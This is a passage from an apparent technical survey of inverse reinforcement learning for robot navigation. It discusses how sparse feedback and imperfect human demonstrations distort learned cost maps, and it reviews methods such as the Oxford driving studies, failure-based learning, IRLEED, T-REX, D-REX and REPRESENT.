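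A network that learns to label images gets the correct label for every pixel. *Incorporating Human Domain Knowledge into Large Scale Cost Function Learning* (Wulfmeier, Rao and Posner, 2016) points out that in inverse reinforcement learning, the error signal is concentrated around the demonstrated path, because the planner rarely strays far from it. On the Oxford maps described below, a 15-metre path crosses about 60 of 10,000 cells. The model's expected visits spread over more cells, but far from the path they are too small to matter.

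This shortage would remain even with a perfect driver, who would never drive into a wall or down a flight of stairs and so would leave those cells with no demonstrated visits. Demonstrator error is a separate problem that gives the wrong value of U(x) to cells that do receive feedback. Adding drivers with different habits can cancel out their individual errors, but it won't fix the shortage, because they will all avoid the walls and stairs.

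When both problems occur together, an error on visited ground spreads to unvisited ground. Adding the six detours across open fields that earlier outweighed the road driver's example brings the total for grass down to −4. The same step now changes the weights to 0.7 and 0.96, so the stairs cost 0.85 instead of 0.92. If other drivers steer around grass, their examples will correct its cost directly, but the cost of stairs gets no such direct correction until the planner tries to use them.

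A large network can also make a demonstrator's error harder to detect. Because the cost it assigns to each cell depends on the cell's surroundings, it may be able to distinguish a detour from the shorter route, for example if the detour passes a bench. Assigning a low cost to ground near benches would then reproduce the detour exactly. The ratio of demonstrated to planned cost would look excellent even though the robot had learned a preference that nobody holds.

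The method identifies danger only through what people do. In *Off-road Autonomous Vehicles Traversability Analysis and Trajectory Planning*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2019) trained separate networks on three sets of demonstrations in scenes with negative obstacles, such as ditches. In the first set the driver avoided the obstacles, in the second the vehicle crossed only those that blocked the way, and in the third it crossed all of them. The three networks learned different cost functions from the same kind of terrain. The researchers made up the crossings to represent a more capable vehicle, but a driver's careless crossing would affect the costs in the same way.

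### The Oxford driving study

*Watch This* (Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner, 2016), from Oxford, was the first large test of the method on real driving. Over a year, thirteen people drove a modified golf cart more than 120 kilometres along footpaths and cycle lanes in Milton Keynes. The researchers cut the recordings into more than 25,000 trajectories of about 15 metres and trained the network on 95 per cent of them. Its input was a 25-metre-wide grid of 25-centimetre cells. Each cell recorded the mean and variance of the laser points' height, and whether the cell was visible to the scanners.

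Before counting visits, the researchers removed repeated states so that a stationary vehicle did not keep adding visits to one cell. Otherwise, if the log holds ten positions a second, a driver who waits six seconds for a pedestrian would add 60 visits to a single cell, as many as the whole 15-metre path contributes. The update would then lower the cost of whatever ground the cart had stopped on.

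The researchers compared three networks with a hand-made cost map, which treated cells with a large variance in height as obstacles, widened those obstacles to allow for the vehicle's size, and counted unseen cells as blocked. The basic network used only convolutions. The second added pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window and so makes a feature's exact position less important. The third ran a pooled and an unpooled branch side by side.

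| Cost map | Negative log-likelihood | Modified Hausdorff distance | Drivable paths missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made | 78.13 | 0.284 | 44.1% |
| Basic network | 69.35 | 0.221 | 47.1% |
| Pooling network | 69.73 | 0.230 | 100% |
| Two-branch network | 65.39 | 0.200 | 20.6% |

The first two scores measure how well each map predicts human driving, and lower is better for both. Negative log-likelihood measures how improbable the human paths are under the model. To compute the modified Hausdorff distance, one averages the distance from each point on one path to the nearest point on the other, repeats this in the opposite direction, and takes the larger average.

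For the last column, the researchers added artificial paths that hit obstacles, set a cost threshold at which each learned map rejected all of them, and counted how many real human paths the map also rejected. The two-branch network rejected less than half as many human paths as the hand-made map. The basic network predicted human driving much better than the hand-made map but rejected slightly more human paths. Sparse feedback can explain this, because the prediction scores depend mainly on ground that people use, while the threshold depends on obstacles, which the demonstrations avoid. A single collision path with a low learned cost also lowers the threshold for every path, which may be why the pooling network rejected all of them.

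The test was probably a little too easy for the networks. According to Wulfmeier, the trajectories overlapped by 50 to 60 per cent, and the researchers split them at random, so many test paths must have covered some of the same ground as training paths. That could have inflated the learned maps' scores but not the hand-made map's.

In another test, one laser scanner was tilted one degree from its assumed position. The hand-made map then showed false obstacles almost everywhere and missed 97.1 per cent of drivable paths, compared with 52.5 per cent for the two-branch network. People had driven over the ground that now looked uneven, so their demonstrations supplied the feedback needed to correct the cost of that ground.

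All the learned maps had blurred costs around obstacles. Wulfmeier and colleagues attribute this to the drivers keeping to the middle of the path, which is good driving but gave the networks little information about exactly where safe ground ends. They suggest adding artificial collisions to the training data, as discussed in the next section.

### False obstacles beyond the demonstrated path

In a follow-up study on the same data, the learned maps showed obstacles that did not exist, starting about 13 metres from the vehicle, which was also the length of the demonstrations. Wulfmeier and colleagues explain that during training the planner sometimes visited ground beyond that distance, which the demonstrations never reached.

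Unlike the stairs, distant ground did receive feedback, but this could only raise its cost, because U(x) was positive wherever the planner went there and could never be negative. Laser points are sparser farther from the vehicle, so the network could distinguish distant ground from similar ground nearby and give it a separate, high cost. Recording more trajectories of the same length would only strengthen the effect.

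Wulfmeier presents the false obstacles as a safety benefit, because engineers can set how far out the robot relies on its sensors by changing the length of the demonstrations. That may be acceptable for a planner that looks only ten metres ahead. But the false obstacles appear at the same distance whether the view is clear or obstructed, so they don't show how reliable the sensors are. Setting U(x) to zero for cells beyond the end of the demonstration would be a more direct solution, but the Oxford studies do not report trying this.

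In 2022, Lee and colleagues used a different remedy for highway driving, adding a term that pulls the cost of unvisited states towards zero, according to *Learning Risk-Aware Costmaps via Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Off-Road Navigation* (Triest, Guaman Castro and colleagues, 2023). This removes false obstacles but makes unfamiliar ground look easy to cross, which would be dangerous near a quarry. Assigning unfamiliar ground a high cost also causes problems. *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* reports that its learned map was too cautious where grass gave way to brush and along the edges of drainage channels, and attributes this to a training loss without explicit examples of unusual but passable ground.

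### Pretraining on a hand-made cost map

Wulfmeier and colleagues addressed the missing feedback by training in two stages. First, they trained the network to reproduce the hand-made cost map, which gives a target for every cell and needs no human labelling because a program computes it from the laser data. Then they trained it on the demonstrations as before, but with a lower learning rate and early stopping, so that the second stage would not erase what the network had learned in the first.

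| Cost map | Negative log-likelihood | Modified Hausdorff distance |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made | 56.40 | 0.286 |
| Network without pretraining | 47.54 | 0.218 |
| Network with pretraining | 46.77 | 0.182 |

Pretraining reduced the modified Hausdorff distance by 17 per cent, from 0.218 to 0.182, but lowered the negative log-likelihood by less than 2 per cent. These figures are not comparable with the earlier ones because the researchers had shortened the trajectories and rescaled the inputs. Pretraining helped more with recognising obstacles. The pretrained network accepted fewer collision paths for a given share of drivable paths found. It came close to the precision of the hand-made map while finding many more drivable paths.

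The hand-made map marked cells as obstacles when the range of heights in them exceeded a threshold, so it wrongly blocked slopes and underpasses and treated some stairs as passable. In the examples the researchers show, the pretrained network corrected both kinds of mistake. Drivers went up slopes, which lowered the cost of slopes. Nobody drove on stairs, but a map that gives stairs a low cost will send the planner over them during training, and those visits raise the cost. The planner's mistakes after pretraining can therefore help correct the costs. An error that blocks good ground is harder to correct because it lasts until some driver crosses that ground.

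Pretraining did not remove the false obstacles at 13 metres. They appeared in all the learned maps, presumably because the second stage of training brought back the one-sided feedback.

The networks in the Oxford experiments learned from the plain difference in visits and were not compared with networks trained on the balanced difference. The results show that a network can learn useful costs from many imperfect drivers, but not whether balancing would have improved those costs.

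*Trailblazer* (2025) notes that many newer methods still pretrain a network on hand-made cost maps and then refine it.

### Ranking a legged robot's paths by energy use

Pretraining fills in missing feedback but does not correct a demonstrator's bad choices. Such choices are a particular problem with legged robots, because a person steering one by remote control cannot feel how hard its motors are working. Gan, Grizzle and colleagues supplied this information from the robot's own measurements in *Energy-based Legged Robots Terrain Traversability Modeling via Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They recorded over 1,000 trajectories of a four-legged Mini-Cheetah robot on a university campus. For each trajectory, they calculated the energy used from the torque and movement of the joints, then divided it by the trajectory's length.

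During training, the program draws two trajectories at random. Let A be the more efficient one and B the other. Alongside the usual visitation difference, the program adds the loss

−log [e^(−C(A)) / (e^(−C(A)) + e^(−C(B)))],

where C is the total cost of a trajectory. The fraction is the model's probability that A is the better path. If the model gives both the same cost, the fraction is one half, and the loss pushes the cost of A's cells down and the cost of B's cells up. The push weakens as the model becomes more confident in the right order.

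| Measure on test data | Visitation difference only | With energy ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.773 | 0.813 |
| Hausdorff distance | 8.15 | 9.91 |
| Pairs ranked correctly by energy | 40.0% | 64.1% |
| Average energy use of planned paths (J) | 0.0463 | 0.0418 |

The ranking loss made the model worse at predicting the demonstrations but cut the energy use of its planned paths by about 10 per cent in a simulator. One would expect both results if the operators' routes wasted energy. Prediction scores alone are therefore a poor test of a correction for demonstrator error. But the ranking loss changes costs only along the recorded trajectories, so ground that the robot never crossed still gets no direct feedback.

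### Off-road maps that express uncertainty

Another response to missing feedback is to measure where the network's predictions are uncertain. In 2023, Triest and colleagues trained 16 networks on about an hour of off-road driving in an all-terrain vehicle. The networks' predictions should be similar on familiar ground and differ elsewhere. The researchers combined the 16 predictions for each cell into one cost using conditional value-at-risk, the average of the predictions above a chosen percentile. At the 90th percentile, this depends on only the one or two highest predictions, so a cell gets a high cost if even one network predicts a high cost for it. The robot can instead use the average of the lowest predictions, which lets it drive more boldly.

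On separate test drives, the best networks had a modified Hausdorff distance of 1.79, compared with 3.22 for a map that marked tall objects as obstacles. A linear cost function scored 1.85, so most of the improvement came from learning the costs, and using a deep network added very little. On a 1.6-kilometre course, the safety driver intervened seven times with the obstacle map, three times with the average of the networks, and four times each with the cautious and bold settings. These counts are too small to rank the risk settings, although the cautious vehicle took longer routes around tall grass.

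Measuring disagreement between the networks cannot detect a demonstrator's errors. If a driver's detours over grass lower its cost, all 16 networks learn the same low cost, and the map assigns it high confidence.

The researchers reduced one kind of demonstrator error by training on 7.5-second windows and treating the end of each window as the goal. Suppose a driver crosses open grass in two straight legs of 12 cells each when the direct route takes 20. If a window ends at the corner, each leg is the shortest route between its own endpoints, so the detour doesn't distort the learned costs. But short windows also remove evidence of deliberate choices. A window from the middle of the 30-cell road route starts and ends on the road, so the planner will probably stay on the road, and the example no longer shows that the driver preferred the road to grass.

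### Dense targets and reweighted visits in recent work

*TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) gives the network a target for many more cells without using a hand-made cost map. While the network learns costs from about four hours of driving, it also learns to predict what the surrounding terrain will look like, using targets from later in the same drive, when the vehicle has seen the ground from closer up. The method masks cells that the vehicle never observed from within ten metres, because their targets would be unreliable.

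They tested three kinds of target: terrain shape, terrain class (such as trail or rock), and general visual features from a pretrained image model. Every version trained on the same number of demonstrations. The table gives the modified Hausdorff distance on unused parts of the training site and on a second site.

| Additional prediction target | Training site | Second site |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.774 | 1.540 |
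| Visual features | 1.540 | 1.462 |
| Terrain class | 1.488 | 1.423 |
| Terrain shape | 1.414 | 1.441 |
| All three | 1.394 | 1.399 |

With all three targets, the distance fell by 21 per cent on the training site and 9 per cent on the second. Without the additional targets, a much smaller network did better than the large one, scoring 1.525 and 1.496. This is good evidence that sparse feedback limited the larger network, which outperformed the smaller one only when it had the additional targets. Learned costs were not always necessary, though, since a hand-designed formula, with coefficients tuned on the demonstrations and applied to the predicted terrain, scored 1.397 on the second site.

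The method also normalises visits, which in effect applies balanced weighting to each example separately. Triest and colleagues mention this normalisation only as an implementation detail in an appendix and do not compare results with and without it, so its contribution is unknown.

Normalising does not correct for slow driving. The program adds a visit for every recorded state, so if the states are evenly spaced in time, a driver who covers half of a path at half speed gives that half two-thirds of the visits. Unless the planner slows down in the same places, the update lowers the cost of the ground where the driver was being careful.

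Zhang, Sikchi and colleagues (2025), in *CREStE*, changed the visitation difference itself, for a small robot that navigates city streets and parks. They first train on demonstrations alone and find the places where the planner and the person disagree. A program then generates alternative paths by shifting points on the person's route, and a human operator marks the unacceptable ones. In the next round of training, the marked paths share the positive side of the update with the planned path:

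U(x) = (1 − α) × planned share + α × marked share − demonstrated share.

Suppose a driver takes 24 cells to cross a lawn when the planned path takes 20, and the operator marks a path with 18 cells of grass and 4 of flower bed. With α = 0.5, the total is −0.09 for grass and +0.09 for flower bed. As with balanced weighting, the driver's four extra cells have no effect. The cost of flower beds rises, which the ordinary visitation difference could not achieve because neither the driver's path nor the planned path crosses one.

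Zhang and colleagues trained otherwise identical systems with and without the marked paths and tested both on real robots, twice on each of five routes of roughly 100 metres. They report that the marked paths reduced human interventions by 70 per cent in places that were in the training data and by 69 per cent in new ones. In one new park, interventions fell from 8.57 per 100 metres to none. The improvement is large, but the system with marked paths also learned from additional human judgements, so it is unclear from this comparison how much of the improvement came from the new weighting.

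## Weighting demonstrations by quality, including failed ones

In the city-navigation study, a program generated the unacceptable paths and an operator only marked them. People also record bad paths themselves, for example when a learner driver clips a kerb or an operator rehearses collisions in a simulator. Using these recordings requires judging whole demonstrations, or the people who gave them, rather than rebalancing the counts of individual cells.

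### Learning from failed demonstrations

A failed demonstration can raise the cost of the ground it crosses, just as a planned path can in LEARCH. A planned path may cross good ground, though, and it stops affecting the costs once the planner reproduces the demonstration. A failed demonstration stays in the training data throughout, and it can cross a ditch or a flight of stairs that neither a careful driver nor the planner would enter. But most of the choices in a drive that ended in a ditch may have been sensible, and the label "failed" does not identify the bad ones.

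Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, extended the maximum entropy model to use both kinds of recording. Let f(S) and f(F) be the average feature counts of the successful and failed demonstrations, and let f̄_S and f̄_F be the counts the model expects from the same starting points. The method looks for the choice probabilities that

maximise H + θ·z − (λ/2)‖θ‖²

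subject to f̄_S = f(S) and f̄_F − f(F) = z.

H is the entropy of the choices. The first constraint is the usual requirement that the model match the successful demonstrations. The second only defines z as the difference between the model and the failures. For a given z, the best θ is z/λ, which turns the last two terms of the objective into ‖z‖²/(2λ). The method therefore rewards the model for differing from the failures, and a smaller λ makes the reward larger.

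The solution has two sets of cost weights, and the planner uses their sum:

- w_S ← w_S + η[f̄_S − f(S)]
- w_F = [f(F) − f̄_F]/λ

The first line is the ordinary maximum entropy update. The second raises the cost of any feature that appears more in the failed drives than the model predicts. Suppose a failed drive crossed 18 cells of grass and 2 of ditch, where the model predicts 20 of grass and none of ditch. With λ = 10, the second line adds 0.2 to the cost of ditch. It subtracts 0.2 from the cost of grass, because the drive crossed less grass than predicted.

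However, ‖z‖² grows with a difference in either direction. Early in training, the model might not yet distinguish ditch from grass, and its expected counts might be 15 cells of grass and 5 of ditch. The same failed drive would then lower the cost of ditch by 0.3, because entering the ditch even more often would move the model away from the failure. Shiarlis and colleagues start with a large λ, so that failures have little effect at first, and reduce it every round. They do this to stop the costs from oscillating, but it should also help here, because the model can learn to avoid ditches from the successful drives before the failures gain influence.

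Shiarlis and colleagues tested the method in a simulation where a robot had to reach a target without hitting a moving obstacle. In one version, the failures showed the robot running into the obstacle. In another, the failed robot also reached the target, so the failures were partly right. In a third, the successful demonstrations ignored the obstacle, and only the failures contained information about it. In all three, adding failures produced behaviour that scored better under the reward behind the successful demonstrations. The advantage persisted when they increased the number of starting positions for successful demonstrations from 5 to 2,000 and kept the failures at 5.

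They also recorded an expert steering a telepresence robot around people, which gave 47 successful trajectories. For safety, they recorded the 59 failures in a simulator, where they deliberately ran into people, followed them or stood too close. The true reward was unknown, so they fitted one reward to the successes and another to the failures, treated both as the truth, and generated new demonstrations from them. Learning from failures again did substantially better than the ordinary method. But the algorithms learned from generated trajectories that fitted the maximum entropy model by construction, and the researchers did not test the learned behavior on a robot.

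The method needs a correct success or failure label for every demonstration. If someone labels a good drive as failed, the update penalises whatever that drive did differently from the model. The method also cannot correct an error that successful and failed drives share. If all of them cross a field in 24 cells instead of 20, the model has to match the 24 cells in the successful drives, and the failed drives show no difference to learn from.

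### Proficiency scores from −1 to +1

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Leveraged Gaussian Processes*, Lee, Choi and Oh object that a failed attempt does not show exactly what to avoid, because it may include desirable behaviour. They instead use negative demonstrations, in which someone pursues the opposite of the expert's goal. Each demonstrator has a proficiency l, from +1 for an expert to −1 for a fully negative demonstrator.

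Lee and colleagues model the reward function as a Gaussian process, which predicts the reward in one state from the rewards in similar states. A formula called a kernel measures the similarity. They multiply the usual kernel by cos(π|l₁ − l₂|/2), where l₁ and l₂ are the proficiencies of two demonstrators. In the approximation they use for computation, the reward of a demonstrator with proficiency l is the expert's reward multiplied by sin(πl/2). This factor is 1 for an expert (l = 1), 0.71 at l = 0.5, 0 at l = 0, and −1 at l = −1.

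When proficiency is positive, the factor works like an inverse temperature. At zero, the demonstrator chooses at random and provides no information. Negative values let the algorithm learn from behaviour that is reliably wrong.

The researchers tested this on a 32-by-32 grid where the reward depended on the distance to coloured objects. They measured the loss in value from following the learned behaviour instead of the best possible behaviour. With 160 demonstrations, 30 per cent of them negative, the loss was 0.12. A Gaussian process method that used only positive demonstrations still had a loss of 0.17 with 320 demonstrations. At 640 demonstrations, both methods had a loss of 0.08. Negative examples did not always help. With ten demonstrations, the loss was 0.79 when half were negative and 0.66 when all were positive.

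Every demonstration in these tests had a proficiency of exactly +1 or −1, and the negative ones came from a simulated agent that maximised the inverted reward, which real people rarely do. The algorithm does not estimate proficiency, so somebody has to supply it, and a wrong sign does a lot of damage. If a novice drives 28 cells of road correctly and then hits a kerb, a score of −1 would count the correct driving as evidence against road. The algorithm also does not correct a habit that all the positive demonstrators share, because it treats their +1 scores as correct.

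### Two drivers of different reliability

To see what reliability weights can do, suppose grass has a true cost of 1 per cell and mud has a true cost of 2. Ana makes 100 trips across grass, each time choosing between a short route and one that is two cells longer. Ben does the same on mud. Ana's inverse temperature is 1, so she takes the short route with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2)), or about 88 times in 100. Ben is less careful, with an inverse temperature of 0.25, so he takes the short route with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.25 × 4)), or about 73 times in 100.

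An algorithm that assumes an inverse temperature β estimates the cost per cell as ln(short trips/long trips)/(2β). The estimates depend on what it assumes about each driver:

| Assumed β for Ana | Assumed β for Ben | Cost of grass | Cost of mud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 4.0 | 0.5 |

Treating the drivers as equally reliable makes mud look half as costly as grass, when it is actually twice as costly, because Ben's carelessness lowers the estimated cost of mud. The correct values of β recover both costs. Swapping the two values makes grass look eight times as costly as mud, which is much worse than using no weights.

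Counting each of Ben's trips as a quarter of a trip would leave the estimate at 0.5, because all the evidence about mud comes from Ben and his trips would still split 73 to 27. Giving a person's trips less weight helps only when better evidence about the same terrain is available. Setting Ben's β to 0.25 would change the estimate, because β determines how the algorithm interprets his trips.

With only these trips, the algorithm could not tell whether Ben is careless or mud has a low cost. It needs trips on which both drivers face the same choice. If Ben also drives Ana's grass routes, he takes the short one about 62 times in 100. His log-odds, ln(62/38), are about a quarter of Ana's, ln(88/12). If both drivers have the same goals, this is evidence that Ben's β is a quarter of hers.

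### Estimating bias and precision together

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* turns this comparison into an algorithm called IRLEED. For each demonstrator i, it estimates the inverse temperature β_i and the perception error ε_i described earlier, which the researchers call precision and bias. It estimates these together with the shared cost weights w, choosing the values that make the recorded behaviour most probable.

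Let f(D_i) be the average feature counts of person i's demonstrations, and f̄_i the counts the model expects from that person. In terms of costs, the updates are

- w ← w + η Σ β_i[f̄_i − f(D_i)], summed over all demonstrators
- ε_i ← ε_i + η β_i[f̄_i − f(D_i)]
- β_i ← β_i + η (w + ε_i)·[f̄_i − f(D_i)]

People with high precision have the most influence on the shared costs. The bias update uses only one person's data and accounts for behaviour that the shared costs don't explain. The last update, to β, compares the average cost of the paths the model expects with the average cost of the paths the person took. If mud costs 2 and Ben's β starts at 1, the model expects him to take the long route on about 2 per cent of his trips. He takes it on 27 per cent, so his average cost is higher than expected and his β falls.

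Setting every β_i to 1 and every ε_i to zero gives the ordinary maximum entropy method, which matches the average behaviour of the whole group. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, matching the group's average feature counts also gives the same average reward. The model's own randomised behaviour is limited to that average, but a planner that finds the lowest-cost path under the learned costs can still do better, as it does on a grass field where people take the long route 10 per cent of the time.

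Each person's data still determine only the product β_i(w + ε_i). Ben's trips fit a β of 0.25 and no bias, but they fit equally well if his β is 1 and he thinks grass costs 0.25 and mud 0.5. The algorithm could set the shared costs to zero and attribute everybody's behaviour to personal bias. To prevent this, in the version that uses neural networks, the researchers penalise large personal biases. The penalty favours the explanation that Ben is careless, which is correct in this example but would be wrong if he didn't mind mud.

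The penalty also leads the algorithm to treat a shared error as part of the true cost. If every driver underestimates the cost of mud by 1, the penalty is smallest when the algorithm lowers the shared cost by 1 and assigns no individual biases. The algorithm can separate people's errors from the true costs only to the extent that the errors differ and cancel out.

The researchers first tested IRLEED on small grids, with five simulated demonstrators and 121 combinations of bias and precision. On average, it earned 30.3 per cent more reward than maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The advantage was greatest when demonstrators were precise but biased. But their biases were independent random numbers with an average of zero, so the test favoured a method that relies on biases cancelling out.

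The next tests used two simulated control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft, with three demonstrators each. The table shows each algorithm's return as a multiple of the best demonstrator's when the algorithm learned only from recordings. IQ-Learn is a standard method that treats all demonstrators alike. ILEED is an earlier method that estimates skill but copies actions directly and has no term for bias.

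| Task and demonstrators' errors | IQ-Learn | ILEED | IRLEED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole, random and biased | 0.96 | 1.38 | 1.56 |
| Pole, biased only | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Lander, random and biased | 0.81 | 0.84 | 1.34 |
| Lander, random only | 1.05 | 1.06 | 1.18 |
| Lander, biased only | 0.99 | 0.85 | 1.14 |
| Lander, neither | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.98 |

IRLEED helped most when the demonstrators were both erratic and biased, and made little difference when they were good. The comparison with ILEED on biased landings supports including a separate bias term, although ILEED also ignores how actions affect later states, which may explain part of the difference.

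For human data, the researchers used recordings of skilled people playing two Atari games, together with recordings of a trained program. Adding the human games to the program's raised IRLEED's score from 768 to 910 in Space Invaders and from 8,049 to 9,336 in Q\*bert. IQ-Learn scored 755 and 8,182 on the combined data. The people had higher average scores than the program, but their recordings were hard to learn from because they came from web browsers, with different colours and frame rates. The experiment therefore shows that IRLEED can combine mismatched sources, but gives little evidence about whether it can correct human mistakes.

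In a final test, a simulated one-legged robot learned to hop from demonstrations by an expert, a half-trained program and a barely trained program. IRLEED did better than IQ-Learn on the mixture, but neither did as well as when it learned from the expert alone. Someone who knows which demonstrations are good may therefore get better results by discarding the rest.

IRLEED needs to know who gave each demonstration, but not how skilled they are. If a careful driver and a careless one share a label, the algorithm fits a single bias and precision to both, so the careless driver's trips reduce the influence of the careful driver's. The researchers give no guarantee that IRLEED recovers a better reward than the ordinary method, and they examined the recovered rewards only in the grid experiments.

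### When reliability depends on the place or the time

A single β cannot describe a driver who is reliable on the road but clumsy among trees. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaces the number with a function β(x) of the state, computed from its features. The probability of a path is then proportional to

exp(−Σ β(x)C(x)),

where the sum runs over the cells of the path.

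The cost and the inverse temperature β appear only as a product, so a tree cell with a cost of 4 and a β of 0.5 has the same effect on a person's predicted path as one with a cost of 2 and a β of 1. Lerner therefore needs several identified people who share one cost function but differ in their patterns of reliability. If everyone is equally clumsy among trees, their behaviour looks the same as if trees had a low cost.

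A low β(x) also reduces a cell's effective cost, so the model oddly predicts that a person who is unreliable among trees will be drawn to them, but a real driver who knows that trees are difficult may keep well away. Lerner shows one small grid example in which the method recovered the parameters that had generated the data, but did not run the planned experiments with human players.

Reliability can also change with practice, which violates Lerner's assumption that each person's trips are independent and equally skilled. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) models a person who is still learning what they want. At each step, the person chooses according to a current estimate of the reward, and the total error of these estimates over T steps stays below a bound f(T). If f(T) grows more slowly than T, the average error shrinks towards zero, which is a reason to give late demonstrations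 more weight than early ones. This weighting helps only if practice removes the error, but a driver can repeat a bad habit for years.

### Learning from ranks

Ranking methods use only comparisons of which demonstration in a pair is better, so they don't require an estimate of how good each one is. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation), which trains a neural network to assign lower total cost to better-ranked demonstrations. T-REX uses the same loss that the legged-robot study in the previous section used to rank paths by energy.

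Suppose three people cross the field of grass in 24, 26 and 30 cells, and someone ranks the shorter crossings higher. If grass costs c per cell, the model's probability that the 24-cell path is better than the 30-cell path is 1/(1 + e^(−6c)). This probability increases with c, so minimizing the loss raises c. Plain LEARCH would lower it, because all three paths are longer than the planner's. With a positive cost for grass, the planner takes the 20-cell route, which nobody demonstrated.

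A learner can do better than its demonstrators because the ranking shows which changes are improvements. But it still has to infer what made one demonstration better than another. If the shorter crossings also happened to pass through more shade, the network might learn to seek shade.

Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games. The demonstrations came from partly trained programs and were ranked by their true scores. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games and more than doubled its score in four. In Breakout it scored 221, against 32 for the best demonstration. In the eighth game, Hero, it scored 0, while the best demonstration scored 13,235. T-REX also did worse than the demonstrations in one setting of a task with a simulated four-legged robot.

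A learned reward can be wrong even when the program trained on it scores highly. In Q\*bert, T-REX scored 32,346, against 800 for the best demonstration, by repeating a trick that lured an enemy off the edge of the board. Yet its learned reward matched the true reward poorly on play better than the demonstrations. In Pong, the learned reward overfitted to the demonstrations and favoured long games over winning.

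Random mistakes in the ranking do limited harm. If 15 per cent of comparisons between 24-cell and 30-cell crossings are wrong, the fitted cost of grass is ln(85/15)/6, or 0.29. It turns negative only when more than half of the comparisons are wrong. In a simulated hopping task, T-REX still worked with up to about 15 per cent of pairs ranked wrongly. Brown and colleagues paid online workers to compare videos of the Atari demonstrations. The workers ranked 63 to 88 per cent of pairs correctly, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five games out of eight. Averaging the workers' answers would not have removed an error they all shared, such as mistaking slow driving for careful driving.

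Another experiment used recordings of novice human players. With correct ranks, T-REX did significantly better than the best human recording in three games and failed to beat it in two, Montezuma's Revenge and Ms. Pac-Man. The researchers also ranked demonstrations from a program in training by the order in which it produced them, assuming that later attempts were better. This ranking worked about as well as the true one in most of the simulated robot tasks.

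#### Making the ranks automatically

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduces D-REX, or Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation, which ranks trajectories without human rankings. D-REX first trains a program to copy the demonstrator's actions, then generates trajectories in which the program acts randomly at some steps. It varies the amount of randomness and ranks trajectories with less of it higher. T-REX then learns a reward from these ranks. The method assumes that the demonstrator is better than random and that adding noise makes performance worse.

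On the field of grass, noise makes a 24-cell crossing even longer, so D-REX correctly learns that extra grass is bad. But D-REX does not correct every habit. If a driver always keeps close to a hedge, adding random steering to a copy of that driver will move it away from the hedge. The noisy paths will then include fewer cells beside the hedge, and D-REX will rank them lower, so it will learn that driving beside hedges is good. Recording more drivers will not correct this error if they all have the same habit.

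Brown and colleagues also prove a sufficient condition for beating the demonstrator, for rewards that are weighted sums of features. The best possible return must exceed the demonstrator's by more than

e + 2δ/(1 − γ),

where δ is the largest error in the learned reward at any state, γ is the discount factor, and e measures how far the feature counts of the trained behaviour are from those of the best behaviour. With γ = 0.99, the second term is 200 times δ. It is therefore easier to guarantee an improvement on a poor demonstrator than on a good one, and the guarantee still requires an accurate reward. Brown and colleagues report large improvements over the demonstrator in simulated robot tasks and Atari games, without human ranks.

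### Separating style from skill

Two people can do a task differently without either being worse at it. Xue, Chen and Gombolay (2025), in *Better Than Diverse Demonstrators*, call their method REPRESENT. It gives the demonstrators who use strategy i the reward

R_i = R₀ + α_i R̃_i,

where R₀ is the reward for the task itself, R̃_i is the preference for a certain style, and α_i sets the importance of style.

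For each strategy, the program first learns a rough reward and a way of acting from the imperfect demonstrations. As in D-REX, it adds increasing amounts of noise to the behaviour. It fits an S-shaped curve to show how the total rough reward changes with noise, then trains R₀ and the style rewards together to follow these curves. One penalty keeps the style rewards small, so that anything the strategies have in common goes into R₀, and another keeps the styles distinct.

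Xue and colleagues tested this on three simulated robots with two strategies each. On the one-legged hopping robot, the learned task reward correlated at 0.95 with the true one, compared with 0.65 for D-REX trained on the mixed demonstrations. A policy trained on the learned task reward earned 1,692, while the average demonstration earned 1,393. D-REX earned less than 1 on this robot, but on a running robot it earned 3,149 to REPRESENT's 3,540. Mixing styles may have hurt D-REX on the hopping robot, since a policy trained to imitate two ways of moving can fail at both.

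In a test with human demonstrations, people used a keyboard to make a simulated robot arm push a kettle to a burner, either by its body or by its handle. The score was the negative of the kettle's distance from its goal, added up over time. The demonstrations scored −122.9 and −174.5. REPRESENT did only slightly better with the corresponding style rewards, scoring −121.9 and −169.2, but it reached −106.5 with the task reward alone. The only other method tested was direct copying, which did far worse than the people.

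REPRESENT needs a correct strategy label for each demonstration. Wrong labels would mix the styles together and could leave part of one style in the task reward. Xue and colleagues name the need for known labels as a limitation. The method also needs the rough reward to be mostly right, because it uses that reward to judge whether noise made the behaviour better or worse. If everyone holds the kettle too high regardless of strategy, the program will treat the extra height as part of the task, because all the strategies share it.

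### Data sets of known relative quality

Some organisations know how skilled different groups of their demonstrators are, for example specialists, experienced general doctors and new ones. *SPRINQL* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2024) uses this kind of information by taking several sets of demonstrations ranked by quality, usually with very few from experts. It learns only from these recordings.

The algorithm first learns a reference reward with the ranking loss from T-REX, which compares demonstrations from different sets. An added penalty keeps the rewards within each set similar. Each set's weight is its average reference reward divided by the sum of the averages for all sets. If three sets average 6, 3 and 1, their weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The algorithm then learns a reward whose best behaviour matches the weighted mixture of demonstrations, with a second penalty for departing from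 the reference reward. This second penalty is important because a few expert demonstrations are not enough to estimate what experts do, however heavily they are weighted.

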